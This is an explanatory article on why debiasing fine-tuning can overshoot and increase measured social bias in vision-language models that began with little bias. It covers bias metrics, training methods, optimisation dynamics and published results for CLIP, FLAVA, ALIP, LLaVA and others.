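# When debiasing fine-tuning raises bias in vision-language models that had little

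## Measured bias and how fine-tuning is used to reduce it

Vision-language models are AI systems that process images and text together. They rank photographs for a search query, write captions and answer questions about pictures. Many treat men and women, or people of different races, unevenly when nothing in the query calls for it. Debiasing fine-tuning is further training of a model, or of a small module attached to it, meant to reduce this bias. Developers usually judge the result by comparing the bias before the training (the baseline bias) with the bias afterwards.

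Suppose a model searches a photo collection with equal numbers of men and women, and the first 100 results for "a photo of a doctor" contain 55 men and 45 women. After a developer fine-tunes the model to correct this, the same search returns 20 men and 80 women. The fine-tuning shifted the results in the intended direction, but so far that they are more uneven than before.

Those numbers are invented, but an experiment suggests that something similar may happen in real models. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five models to reduce gender bias. Bias fell in four of them but rose in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which initially had the least. They suggested that fine-tuning may be too aggressive for a model with only weak bias.

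### Two kinds of vision-language model

A contrastive model scores how well an image and a text match. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers (a vector, or embedding) in a shared space. Multiplying the two vectors together gives the match score. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web to score matching pairs higher than mismatched ones. CLIP only produces scores and does not generate text. To search a collection, a program scores every image against the query and ranks the images by score, so bias shows up in which people rank near the top.

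A generative vision-language model, such as LLaVA or Qwen-VL, takes an image and a question and answers in text. Developers usually build one by joining an image encoder to a large language model. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for instance, combines a CLIP image encoder of 0.3 billion parameters with a language model of 13 billion, so nearly all of its parameters are in the language model. Bias in these models appears in their answers. To measure it, Girrbach and colleagues showed models 5,000 photographs of people, after filtering out pictures that revealed a job, and asked questions such as whether the person could work under pressure, with the options "yes", "no" and "unsure". They compared the average probability of "yes" for pictures of men with that for pictures of women.

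### Scores with and without a direction

For contrastive models the usual score is MaxSkew, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, devised for candidate searches at LinkedIn. It looks at the top k results and compares each group's share with its fair share:

MaxSkew@k = the maximum, over all groups, of ln(share of the group among the top k ÷ fair share of the group)

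In the doctor example, the fair share is 0.50. The men's skew is ln(0.55/0.50), about 0.095, and the women's is ln(0.45/0.50), about −0.105, so MaxSkew is 0.095. It would also be 0.095 if the results were 45 men and 55 women. MaxSkew doesn't show which group is overrepresented, although the signs of the groups' individual skews do. Geyik and colleagues point out that NDKL, a related score that adds up the imbalance at every depth of the ranking, has the same limitation.

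MaxSkew values from different tests are also hard to compare. With two equal groups, the highest possible score is ln 2, about 0.69, which occurs when every result shows the same group. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) divided people into twelve combinations of race and gender and looked at the top twelve images. In that test, even the smallest possible imbalance, with one combination appearing twice instead of once, gives a score of ln 2.

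The stereotype score shows the direction of a model's bias as well as its size. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) introduced it in a set of tests for text-only language models, and a later dataset, VLStereoSet, extends the tests to images. One item reads "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" and offers "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated, to check that the model can handle language at all). The score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. A score of 50 is balanced, 100 is fully biased toward the stereotype, and 0 is fully biased toward the anti-stereotype. A model that goes from 60 to 40 has therefore switched from favoring stereotypes to favoring anti-stereotypes.

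The stereotype score counts items and ignores margins, so a model that slightly favours the stereotype on every item scores 100. A model that chooses at random scores 50, and researchers often convert the score to a measure of its distance from 50, which hides the direction of the bias. For example, the combined score that Nadeem and colleagues recommend multiplies language ability by min(s, 100 − s)/50, where s is the stereotype score, and this factor is 0.8 for both 60 and 40. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure.

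Some tests of generative vision-language models record the direction of a gender gap, and others don't. Girrbach and colleagues rank models by the proportion of traits, skills or occupations with a statistically significant gap between men and women, regardless of direction. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, subtract the error rate on pictures of women from the error rate on pictures of men. This signed bias is positive when the error rate is higher for men and negative when it is higher for women, and its absolute value is the bias magnitude.

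### The main kinds of debiasing training

Debiasing training needs some signal about what the model should do instead, and the methods differ mostly in where the signal comes from.

One way to reduce bias is to fine-tune on balanced data, such as counterfactual pairs. These are two examples that differ only in a social attribute, such as pictures of a male and a female construction worker in the same scene. Real photographs rarely come in such pairs, so Howard and colleagues generated them. They wrote captions for 260 occupations, varying the person's race, gender and physical characteristics, and used an image generator that keeps the rest of the scene as constant as it can. They made 100 candidates for each set of captions and discarded those in which CLIP could not detect the intended attributes. They then fine-tuned CLIP and two other vision-language models, ALIP and FLAVA, on the remaining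 171,000 or so image-text pairs. Within each set, an occupation appears equally often with every group, so associating it with one group does not help a model fit the data.

Anti-stereotype training is more one-sided, because all the examples run against the stereotype (the nurse is a man, the engineer a woman). The model learns from them as it would from any other text. The data don't show when the model has become balanced, so the developer has to find that point by choosing how long and how strongly to train. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, trained language models this way as a comparison for their own method.

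In preference training, each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the common algorithm, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses DPO to teach a model to rewrite sentences with less gender bias, and *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) applies it to four language models with 1,507 pairs of biased and unbiased texts. A vision-language model's prompt also includes an image, but the model may not learn much from it. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) studies models that neglect the image in favour of the text, and found that preference training raised the probability of the preferred answers more when the model had only the text than when it had both.

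Unlearning lowers the probability of text that the model should stop producing. It needs a "forget set" of such text and normally a "retain set" of material to keep. In *WarBias*, Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) built both sets for stereotypes about Ukrainian veterans and displaced people. Each item contains a stereotype to forget, a counter-stereotype to retain, and an unrelated sentence about the same group to check whether the model's general representation of the group has deteriorated. Liu and colleagues also train models to forget stereotypes and retain anti-stereotypes. They note that both objectives push the model in the same direction, so continued training can reverse the bias, which they call "bias polarity reversal".

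Researchers can also build the desired answer into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Girrbach and colleagues used |p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|, which is zero when the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each. Because this loss doesn't compare the model's answers for men with those for women, it can fall while the gap between them widens.

Trained add-on modules leave the original model unchanged and learn a small correction to its inputs or outputs. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, placed two trainable vectors in front of CLIP's text query. A second network, the adversary, predicts a person's gender from the match scores, and training adjusts the two vectors until the predictions fail. A model that gave every image the same score would also defeat the adversary but would be useless, so they trained on ordinary image-text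 matching at the same time.

*SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a small network after CLIP's text encoder. It changes "A woman is eating salad" to "A person is eating salad" and trains the network until the neutral sentence is equally close to the "woman" and "man" versions. This method has an explicit point of balance, but it balances distances between sentences, while MaxSkew measures which images a search returns.

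### LoRA and embedding edits

Most of these signals can be used to train all of a model's weights or only a few, and the standard way to train a few is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 128, the setting Girrbach and colleagues chose, adjusts about one million.

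LoRA tends to reduce measured bias less than full fine-tuning does. Averaged over the five models tested, full fine-tuning cut the proportion of occupations with a significant gender gap from 0.56 to 0.29, while LoRA cut it to 0.38. LoRA restricts the form of the update but not its size, so it does not rule out overcorrection.

An embedding edit changes a model's internal vectors without retraining the model. The simplest edit is projection. For gender, it removes from every text vector the component that lies in the span of CLIP's vectors for "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". If these two vectors are the columns of a matrix U, the edit multiplies each text vector by I − U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ. This is a single calculation, with no learning rate or number of steps to set too high. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) describes a different edit, DebiasLens,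 which locates internal units that respond to social attributes and switches off those most strongly tied to bias. An edit can also make a model more biased, but not through excessive training, since the model isn't retrained.

### What counts as weak bias

A weakly biased model is one whose baseline bias is small on a stated test. "Small" can mean small compared with other models, and LLaVA-1.5-13B is weakly biased in this sense. Such a model can still be biased on most traits, since Girrbach and colleagues found a significant gender gap on more than 65% of the personality traits in each of the 22 models they tested.

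A bias can also be called small because it is no larger than the noise in the test. When Xiang and colleagues had Phi-3.5-Vision, a small generative model from Microsoft, caption 2,130 photographs, its signed bias was −0.09 percentage points. With 1,065 photographs of each gender, that is one extra mistake about women. The test counts a caption without gendered words as correct, so a model can also score well by avoiding them. The researchers then had the same model complete sentences about people at work with "his" or "her", and its bias was +13.04 points when the picture showed one person and +35.91 when it showed two. Because Phi-3.5-Vision is weakly biased at captioning but strongly biased at choosing pronouns, calling it either would be misleading without naming the test.

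Measured bias also depends on the images used. Berg and colleagues measured the gender MaxSkew of one version of CLIP at 0.233 on FairFace, a collection of face images, and at 0.034 on another, UTKFace. If the fair share is one half, those scores correspond to splits of roughly 63 to 37 and 52 to 48. After they debiased the model with FairFace images, its bias on UTKFace fell by 37% as measured by MaxSkew but rose by 17% as measured by NDKL.

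### Overshoot and backfire

Overshoot occurs when a correction pushes signed bias past zero to the other side. Backfire occurs when the magnitude of bias is higher after debiasing than before, whatever the cause. The two are often discussed together, but either can occur without the other, as some possible outcomes for the doctor search show.

| Men in the top 100 | Signed bias (points above 50) | MaxSkew@100 | Overshoot? | Backfire? |
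|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 (before training) | +5 | 0.095 | | |
| 52 | +2 | 0.039 | no | no |
| 47 | −3 | 0.058 | yes | no |
| 70 | +20 | 0.336 | no | yes |
| 20 | −30 | 0.470 | yes | yes |

A result of 47 men means the correction has gone too far, though the search is still fairer than it was. With 70 men, the training has strengthened the original bias, and a weaker version of the same training might only have done so more slowly. MaxSkew can show that bias has increased but cannot distinguish a result of 70 men from one of 70 women, so a rise in MaxSkew is not by itself evidence of overshoot. One plausible cause of a rise is too strong an update. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) warns that fine-tuning on too much debiased text can lead to over-correction, depending on the strategy. A rise of a few hundredths may also be measurement error.

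No study appears to focus on whether debiasing fine-tuning increases bias in models that had little. The evidence comes from tables comparing bias before and after fine-tuning, in papers that introduce a new method or benchmark. These papers use different models, social groups and scores, and some of their results contradict the idea.

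## How a correction can leave a nearly neutral model more biased

Let b be a model's signed bias before training and c the correction from training, so that the bias afterwards is b − c. When b is positive, the correction overshoots zero if c is greater than b. It backfires, leaving the model more biased than before, if c is greater than 2b or if c is negative, which adds to the existing bias. When b is negative, the same rules hold with the signs swapped.

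Suppose one training recipe takes 8 points off every model. A bias of 12 falls to 4, while a bias of 3 becomes −5.

| Bias before | Bias after | Change in magnitude | Reduction in magnitude (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | −8 | 50 |
| 12 | 4 | −8 | 67 |
| 8 | 0 | −8 | 100 |
| 6 | −2 | −4 | 67 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | +2 | −67 |
| 1 | −7 | +6 | −600 |

The correction leaves a model more biased if its initial bias is below 4, half the size of the correction. A model that starts between 4 and 8 overshoots neutral but still ends up less biased than it was.

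Debiasing overshot the balanced stereotype score of 50 in TinyBERT, a text-only model. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that TinyBERT's score fell from 58.16 to 46.22, a correction of 11.94 points. The score went from 8.16 points above 50 to 3.78 below it, so the bias reversed direction but shrank by more than half. The same correction would have increased the bias of any model that started between 50 and 55.97. The size of the correction varied between models, however, and the larger BERT moved only 8.62 points, from 60.48 to 51.86.

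Some papers calculate the percentage reduction from signed bias. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) does this for text classifiers, after removing parts of a fine-tuning update that had made them rely on misleading shortcuts. By this measure, the fall from 12 to 4 is a 67% reduction, and the move from 3 to −5 is a 267% reduction. A reduction above 100% means the gap has changed sign, and one above 200% means it is also larger than before.

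### Amount of training and baseline bias

As training continues, the magnitude of a model's bias falls until the correction c equals the initial bias b, then rises, and returns to its starting value when c reaches 2b. A model with a bias of 12 therefore ends up more biased only if the correction exceeds 24, and a model with a bias of 3 only if it exceeds 6. Any biased model has such a curve, so finding one shows that training went on too long but doesn't show that weakly biased models are at special risk.

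The other curve compares models with different baselines after the same training. As the table shows, the percentage reduction peaks where the baseline equals the correction, falls on either side, and is negative for baselines below half the correction. The reduction in points levels off at 8 instead of peaking. A study that reports only percentages could find that its most biased model benefited less than a moderately biased one, even though the training moved both by the same amount.

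Some evidence suggests that debiasing helps more when baseline bias is higher. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested an edit that subtracts a direction associated with biases such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user) from language models' embeddings. The effect was largest in the models with the highest baseline bias. This result is consistent with a correction of the same size in every model, but also with one that removes the same proportion of bias from each, which would not harm a nearly neutral model.

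### Why a large step is not enough

Whether the correction is constant or proportional decides whether baseline bias matters at all. In the simplest account of training it is proportional. Treat signed bias as the only quantity that training changes, and let the loss be ½hb², where h is the curvature, or how sharply the loss rises as bias moves away from zero. The slope of this loss is hb. Gradient descent subtracts the slope multiplied by a step size r:

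new bias = b − rhb = (1 − rh)b

If rh is 0.5, one update reduces biases of 12 and 3 to 6 and 1.5. If rh is 1.5, they become −6 and −1.5, changing sign but still halving in magnitude. If rh is 2.5, they become −18 and −4.5, and their magnitude grows with each further update. The magnitude increases only when rh is greater than 2, whatever the starting bias b. An update strong enough to worsen the bias of a weakly biased model therefore worsens that of a strongly biased model by the same factor.

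*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) sets out this result for any quadratic loss. With many parameters, each direction has its own curvature, and training at step size r diverges along any direction whose curvature is above 2/r. In the paper's example, the curvatures are 20 and 1. A step size of 0.09 works for both, but a step size of 0.11 lowers the limit to about 18, so training diverges along the direction with curvature 20. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, changes the limit (to 3.8/r for the common Polyak form at a setting of 0.9) but doesn't make it depend on the starting point.

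When Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers, the highest curvature tended to climb to 2/r, where r is the step size, and then hover just above it. The loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over longer ones. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that the climb happens only if the curvature starts below the level at which it would settle. Two models given the same step size may therefore respond differently if their curvatures differ. If the correction raises bias in the less biased model, that model's low initial bias may be a coincidence. LLaVA-1.5-13B, the model whose bias rose in the experiment by Girrbach and colleagues, may also have differed from the other four in curvature.

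### Updates that do not shrink with the bias

Baseline bias itself affects the outcome only if the correction stays strong as the bias approaches zero. Several common features of debiasing training can keep it strong.

Training that rewards only anti-stereotypes can push a nearly neutral model past balance. Suppose a model chooses between a stereotype and an anti-stereotype, and p is the probability it gives the anti-stereotype. The usual loss is −log p, which pushes the model's log-odds toward the anti-stereotype with strength 1 − p. This push is 0.80 for a strongly biased model with p = 0.20 and 0.52 for a nearly neutral one with p = 0.48. The second model's bias, measured as distance from 0.5, is fifteen times smaller, but the push is only about a third weaker. Even at p = 0.5, the push is still 0.5. If training used equal numbers of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes as targets, the average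 push would be 0.5 − p, which is zero at balance.

DPO is one-sided in the same way when the preferred answer is always the anti-stereotype. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives the weight on DPO's push as βσ(−βΔ), where β is a setting, σ is the logistic function, and Δ is how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. This weight is always above zero. DPO measures Δ from a reference model, normally the model before training, so Δ starts at zero and the weight starts at β/2, however biased the model is. With β at 0.1, the weight starts at 0.05 and is still 0.027 when Δ reaches 10, by which point training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer by about 22,000.

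*Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) explains that DPO trains towards a preference probability of 1, which requires an infinite log-ratio between the two answers. A related method, IPO, limits the update by stopping at a set margin of 1/(2β), but that margin is not the point at which the model is balanced. If the margin is measured from the original model, as in DPO, IPO comes close to the constant correction in the table above.

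Liu and colleagues compared balanced and one-sided training on Llama-3-8B, a language model with an initial stereotype score of 67.69. When they trained on equal numbers of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes, the score hardly dropped below 50 however long they trained. With DPO, the one-sided method, the score kept falling, and they report that the bias reverses unless the developer controls the settings precisely.

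The slope of ½hb² shrinks as b approaches zero, but the slope of an absolute-value loss, |b|, is 1 on one side of zero and −1 on the other. *Subgradient descent cannot converge for constant step size* (2018) gives an example in which the method starts half a step above zero, jumps to half a step below, and keeps alternating between the two. With steps of 8, a bias of 12 goes to 4, then −4, then 4, while a bias of 3 alternates between −5 and 3. In course notes on optimisation, Davenport (2020) explains that a fixed step, however small, does not guarantee convergence, because the slopes need not approach zero near the solution.

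The loss that Girrbach and colleagues used, |p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|, has this shape. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers, its gradient with respect to the log-odds would be largest near 0.5. But the loss doesn't measure the gap between men and women, so a model with a small gap isn't necessarily near the minimum. In this simple setting, an absolute-value loss also overshoots by at most one step, and fine-tuning steps are usually small. Repeatedly overshooting the minimum could explain a slight rise in bias, but probably not a large one.

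Researchers often train every model for the same number of epochs, or passes through the training data. This is harmless when the push is proportional to the bias. With rh at 0.5, ten steps leave about a thousandth of the original bias, and further steps change almost nothing. But if each step takes off one point regardless of the bias, eight steps take a bias of 3 to −5 and sixteen take it to −13. A fixed schedule doesn't cause overshoot by itself, but it can turn a persistent push into a correction of roughly constant size. Some methods avoid this by checking the bias during training and changing the push.

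**Optimisers that normalise the step.** Most fine-tuning of large models uses Adam or a close relative. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) shows that multiplying every gradient by the same factor leaves the step unchanged, because the factor cancels. On the first step, a gradient of 0.003 moves a parameter as far as a gradient of 0.3 (ignoring a tiny constant in the formula). *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) describes Adam as a soft version of sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient, not its size. Experiments in *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) support a similar reading.

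A weakly biased model trained with Adam may therefore take steps as large as those of a strongly biased one, at least at first. Kingma and Ba also note that the steps usually shrink near an optimum, where gradients from different batches point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged. If the optimum is at balance, Adam should overshoot it by a few steps at most. But one-sided training puts the optimum far beyond balance, so the gradients still point the same way as the model passes balance, and Adam keeps taking steps of nearly full size. A large overshoot seems most likely when one-sided targets, a fixed schedule and a normalising optimiser occur together.

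### A one-sided push without training

Xiang and colleagues showed that one-sided examples can affect models differently, although they studied in-context learning rather than fine-tuning. In in-context learning, a model is given a few worked examples in its prompt and its weights don't change. The researchers gave six generative vision-language models 138 photographs of people at work, half of men and half of women, and had the models complete sentences with "his" or "her". They put up to eight examples in the prompt, in some cases all showing women, and repeated each test with five different draws of examples.

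The table gives signed bias for two of the models in percentage points (positive means more errors about men), with the standard deviation across draws.

| Examples in the prompt | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Idefics3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | −27.54 | −1.45 |
| 2, all women | 9.57 ± 4.18 | 19.71 ± 5.58 |
| 4, all women | 12.75 ± 7.06 | 24.93 ± 1.21 |
| 6, all women | 15.94 ± 5.32 | 28.12 ± 7.14 |
| 8, all women | 27.25 ± 15.45 | 28.99 ± 4.81 |
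| 8, half women and half men | −1.74 ± 1.21 | 6.38 ± 5.58 |

MiniCPM began with many errors about women and none about men. Two examples of women reversed its bias and cut the magnitude by about two thirds. With more examples the magnitude rose again, and at eight it was almost exactly its original value, but in the opposite direction, because the correction was about twice the initial bias. Idefics3 began with a single error, about a woman, so it had almost no bias to remove. Two examples were already far too many, and the magnitude of its bias ended about twenty times higher.

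The gender of the people in the examples explains only part of the change in MiniCPM's bias. Two examples drawn at random also brought its bias close to zero (4.93 ± 5.48), and even eight examples of men reduced it to −8.70. The balanced prompt is therefore a better baseline than the empty one. Compared with the balanced prompt, eight examples of women moved MiniCPM's bias by about 29 points and Idefics3's by about 23.

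Fine-tuning shifted the four nearly neutral models by such different amounts that two of them became no more biased. InternVL3.5 went from −4.35 to 13.04 ± 5.42, but Qwen-VL went from −2.90 to only 2.32 ± 1.30, and Qwen3-VL went from 2.90 to exactly zero. The effects were also smaller in captioning, and the researchers found none when the models answered questions whose answers did not involve gendered words.

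### Corrections in the wrong direction

Bias can also rise without crossing zero, because c is negative. The simplest cause is a debiasing method that assumes the wrong starting direction. Anti-stereotype training that would take a bias of 3 to −5 takes a bias of −3 to −11. Nearly neutral models seem especially prone to this because they may lean slightly either way. Phi-3.5-Vision, the sixth model in the in-context study, already made more errors about men, and eight examples of women raised its bias from 13.04 to 58.84.

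Another possible cause is entanglement. The weights that represent gender also help to represent occupation, age, clothing and much else, so a change aimed at one association can disturb others. *Bias A-head?* (2023) looked for this in BERT by scoring its attention heads, the components that set how much each word's representation draws on the other words, and found that some heads added to the bias while others counteracted it. Debiasing generally reduced the number of biased heads, though all but one of the methods tested also turned some counteracting heads into biased ones.

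This suggests how debiasing could make a nearly neutral model more biased. Suppose a model's bias score of 2 is the sum of +20 from some components and −18 from others. If training removes a quarter of the +20 and three quarters of the −18, the score rises to 15 − 4.5, or 10.5. Before training, this model could have the same score as one with very little bias in any component. The sum is a simplification, since components of a network interact, and the BERT study did not compare weakly and strongly biased models.

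Spillover can also reach attributes the developer wasn't trying to change. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten language models, aiming each at one kind of bias, and found that they often affected other kinds, sometimes for the worse. None of the four was ordinary fine-tuning. A similar problem can arise within a group. In *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups*, Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020) consider the pay gap between women and men, part of which may be a penalty for looking after children. A correction based only on gender ignores that penalty and could leave men who care for children worse off. Similarly, balancing men and women overall in image search results might make an already rare combination of race and gender even rarer.

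To tell overshoot from a correction in the wrong direction, a researcher needs to measure signed bias at several points during training, or after several strengths of the same training. Suppose a model starts with a bias of 3 and ends with a magnitude of 5. If the correction was 8, the final bias is −5, and at half strength it would have been −1, which is better than the baseline. If the correction was −2, the final bias is +5, and at half strength it would have been +4. So if the correction overshot, some weaker version of it should improve the model, whereas a correction in the wrong direction should make the model worse at every strength. Even MaxSkew would show the dip in magnitude, but a single measurement after training may miss it.

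The change of sign is weak evidence when the baseline is close to zero. Idefics3's baseline of −1.45 depends on one photograph, since one more error about a man would have made it zero. For such a model, it helps to know which way the same training moved models with a clear baseline bias. If that training moved those models towards the anti-stereotype and the nearly neutral model went the same way, a one-sided push is the more likely explanation. If the nearly neutral model moved towards the stereotype while the others moved away from it, entanglement is more plausible.

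## CLIP, ALIP and FLAVA: debiasing by training contrastive models

If baseline bias affects the outcome of debiasing, models with different baselines should respond differently to the same training. Howard and colleagues came close to testing this when they fine-tuned three contrastive models, CLIP, FLAVA and ALIP, on the same synthetic photographs with the same settings. ALIP is a close relative of CLIP trained partly on machine-written captions.

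### Balanced synthetic photographs

Stable Diffusion generated the photographs by turning noise into a picture over many small steps. At each step, attention maps determine which words of the caption influence which parts of the picture. Prompt-to-Prompt reuses the maps from one caption for another, so that "an Asian female doctor" and "a Latino male doctor" have much the same pose and background. Reusing the maps for too many steps keeps the person from changing enough, while reusing them for too few lets the background change too. The right number of steps differs from picture to picture, so the researchers varied it at random across the 100 versions of each counterfactual set.

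Most of the 5.4 million images were unusable. The first filter used CLIP to check that images matched their captions and one another, and it removed 87% to 99% of the sets, depending on the attributes. After two more filters, for explicit content and for attributes CLIP could not detect, 13,824 of 312,000 sets remained. The researchers checked 1,200 images by hand before the last filter and found 90.8% correct; after that filter, the figure was 97.5%. The generator had particular trouble with Middle Eastern women, failing to produce a recognisable woman in 12% of attempts.

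The fine-tuning was light, with one pass through the data in batches of 32 and learning rates between 0.000005 and 0.000009. Howard and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each pair of attributes and tested it on the 20% of occupations held back from training. The table gives MaxSkew before and after fine-tuning.

| Attributes | FLAVA | CLIP | ALIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 0.98 → 0.79 (−19%) | 1.02 → 0.77 (−25%) | 1.40 → 1.16 (−17%) |
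| Physical characteristics and gender | 0.92 → 0.81 (−12%) | 0.87 → 0.71 (−18%) | 1.28 → 1.02 (−20%) |
| Physical characteristics and race | 1.12 → 0.97 (−13%) | 1.19 → 0.87 (−27%) | 1.55 → 1.13 (−27%) |

Bias did not increase in any of the models. FLAVA, the least biased model in two of the three rows, improved by the fewest points in all three. But CLIP started with almost as little bias, and its bias fell by about the same percentage as ALIP's, so FLAVA's small gains may be due more to the model itself than to its low starting bias.

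CLIP and FLAVA had little bias here in absolute terms, as well as relative to the other models. In the race-and-gender test, which has 12 groups, CLIP began with an average MaxSkew of about 1.02, roughly what picking the top 12 images at random from a balanced collection would give. A model can score better than chance because the 12 pictures in a counterfactual set share a scene. If the model scores them nearly alike, they tend to be retrieved together, and a complete set has a MaxSkew of zero.

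### Changes of direction that MaxSkew hides

Howard and colleagues also report Bias@K, a signed gender score that is the number of men minus the number of women as a share of the top results. The results on this score are less reassuring.

| Attributes | FLAVA | ALIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | −0.05 → 0.10 | 0.15 → 0.20 | −0.19 → 0.13 |
| Physical characteristics and gender | −0.09 → 0.02 | 0.09 → 0.03 | −0.22 → 0.06 |

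In all four cases that began with too many women, training reversed the direction of the bias. In three of them the bias also shrank, so the training still helped. In the fourth, FLAVA with race-and-gender training, the model that began with the least bias ended with twice as much, now toward too many men. Training ALIP on the same data also increased its bias, but didn't reverse its direction.

The FLAVA result is close to the limit of what the test can detect. With about 32 held-out occupations and 12 images for each, the average score from random picks would have a standard error of about 0.05. FLAVA's starting bias could therefore be zero, and its final bias is only two standard errors from zero.

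Race-and-gender training may pull the models towards a common endpoint, slightly on the male side of balance, rather than correct them all by the same amount. It moved CLIP by 0.32, FLAVA by 0.15 and ALIP by 0.05, and the models finished closer together (0.10 to 0.20) than they started (−0.19 to 0.15). Such a pull would reduce bias in a model that starts further from balance than the endpoint and increase it in one that starts nearer. A weakly biased model would then be at risk even from a push that fades, because the push would fade at the endpoint instead of at balance. It isn't clear why balanced data should lead to an unbalanced endpoint, though one possible cause is the generator's difficulty with some groups of women.

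The models converge similarly on NDKL, which covers the whole ranking. On physical characteristics and gender, NDKL fell from 0.77 to 0.36 for ALIP and from 0.41 to 0.34 for CLIP, but rose slightly for FLAVA, which had the lowest baseline, from 0.38 to 0.40. This was the only rise among the nine NDKL results.

The race-and-gender version of CLIP also improved on real photographs. Its MaxSkew fell 19% on VisoGender (690 pictures of people in work settings), from 0.269 to 0.219, and 12% on PATA (4,934 pictures in 24 kinds of scene), from 0.323 to 0.283. The baselines are far below 1.02, but these tests also have fewer groups, so the lower scores don't show that CLIP is less biased on real images.

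### DeAR: a correction to image vectors

Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023) introduced PATA in *DeAR*, which debiases contrastive models by adding a learned correction to each image vector. They first trained a classifier to predict race, gender and age from the vectors, and froze it. They then trained a single linear layer to produce a correction that keeps the vector close to the original while making the classifier's predictions wrong and uncertain.

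The loss for making the classifier wrong can keep falling after the classifier is only guessing. Seth and colleagues found that this loss, used alone, flipped the classifier's predictions from one group to another instead of lowering its confidence, so they added the uncertainty term.

Their main score resembles MaxSkew, but it counts every image whose match with a caption exceeds 0.1, rather than a fixed number of top results. They averaged it separately over positive captions ("photo of a professor") and negative ones ("photo of the victim of an online crime"). The table compares two versions of CLIP on PATA. Each version is named after its image encoder, with B for base and L for large, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the encoder divides an image into.

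| Attribute and captions | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, positive | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.18 |
| Age, negative | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.23 → 0.29 |
| Gender, negative | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.14 → 0.12 |
| Race, negative | 0.04 → 0.03 | 0.28 → 0.27 |

Low initial bias doesn't explain why debiasing made age bias worse in ViT-L/14. Its age bias was already at least sixteen times as high as that of ViT-B/16, and the smaller model's scores barely moved. Within ViT-L/14, gender bias started lower than age bias, but it fell. Seth and colleagues attribute the increase in age bias to the classifier, which they consider inaccurate. A correction based on wrong guesses about age can increase bias regardless of how biased the model was to begin with.

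ViT-B/16 may not be a good example of a weakly biased model. If nearly every image clears the threshold, the matching images have nearly the same mix of people as the whole collection, and the score is close to zero however the model ranks them. Results for another model, BLIP, also suggest that a low threshold score can hide bias. Seth and colleagues call BLIP relatively bias-free because its threshold scores are so low, yet its age scores were about 0.04 by threshold and 0.17 to 0.19 among the top 100 images. And when Berg and colleagues measured gender MaxSkew in the top 1,000 FairFace images, ViT-B/16 scored higher (0.233) than ViT-L/14 (0.202). So the table is evidence against a simple rule that debiasing harms the least biased model most, but it can't show that debiasing is safe for weakly biased models.

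DeAR raised bias in other models too, and in two cases Seth and colleagues report which group the model favoured before and after.

| Model and test | Before | After | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA, race, positive captions (FairFace) | 0.31 | 0.37 | Middle Eastern → East Asian |
| ALBEF, age, positive captions (PATA) | 0.32 | 0.34 | young → old |
| BLIP, age, negative captions (PATA, top 100) | 0.17 | 0.23 | not reported |

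They attribute the FLAVA result to "going overboard with the optimization" and suggest giving less weight to the part of the loss that makes the classifier wrong about race. Both reversals started from about 0.3, which is not especially low for these tests. BLIP is closer to a weakly biased model, but its score for positive captions fell from 0.19 to 0.15. On the test where BLIP got worse, CLIP ViT-B/32 improved from 0.16 to 0.12.

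A small side experiment further supports the idea. Seth and colleagues trained the classifier together with the correction, as Berg and colleagues had done with their adversary, instead of freezing it. The training never stabilized, and CLIP's skew on PATA changed as follows.

| Attribute | Positive captions | Negative captions |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.10 → 0.23 | 0.19 → 0.19 |
| Race | 0.16 → 0.39 | 0.45 → 0.41 |
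| Gender | 0.09 → 0.18 | 0.21 → 0.19 |

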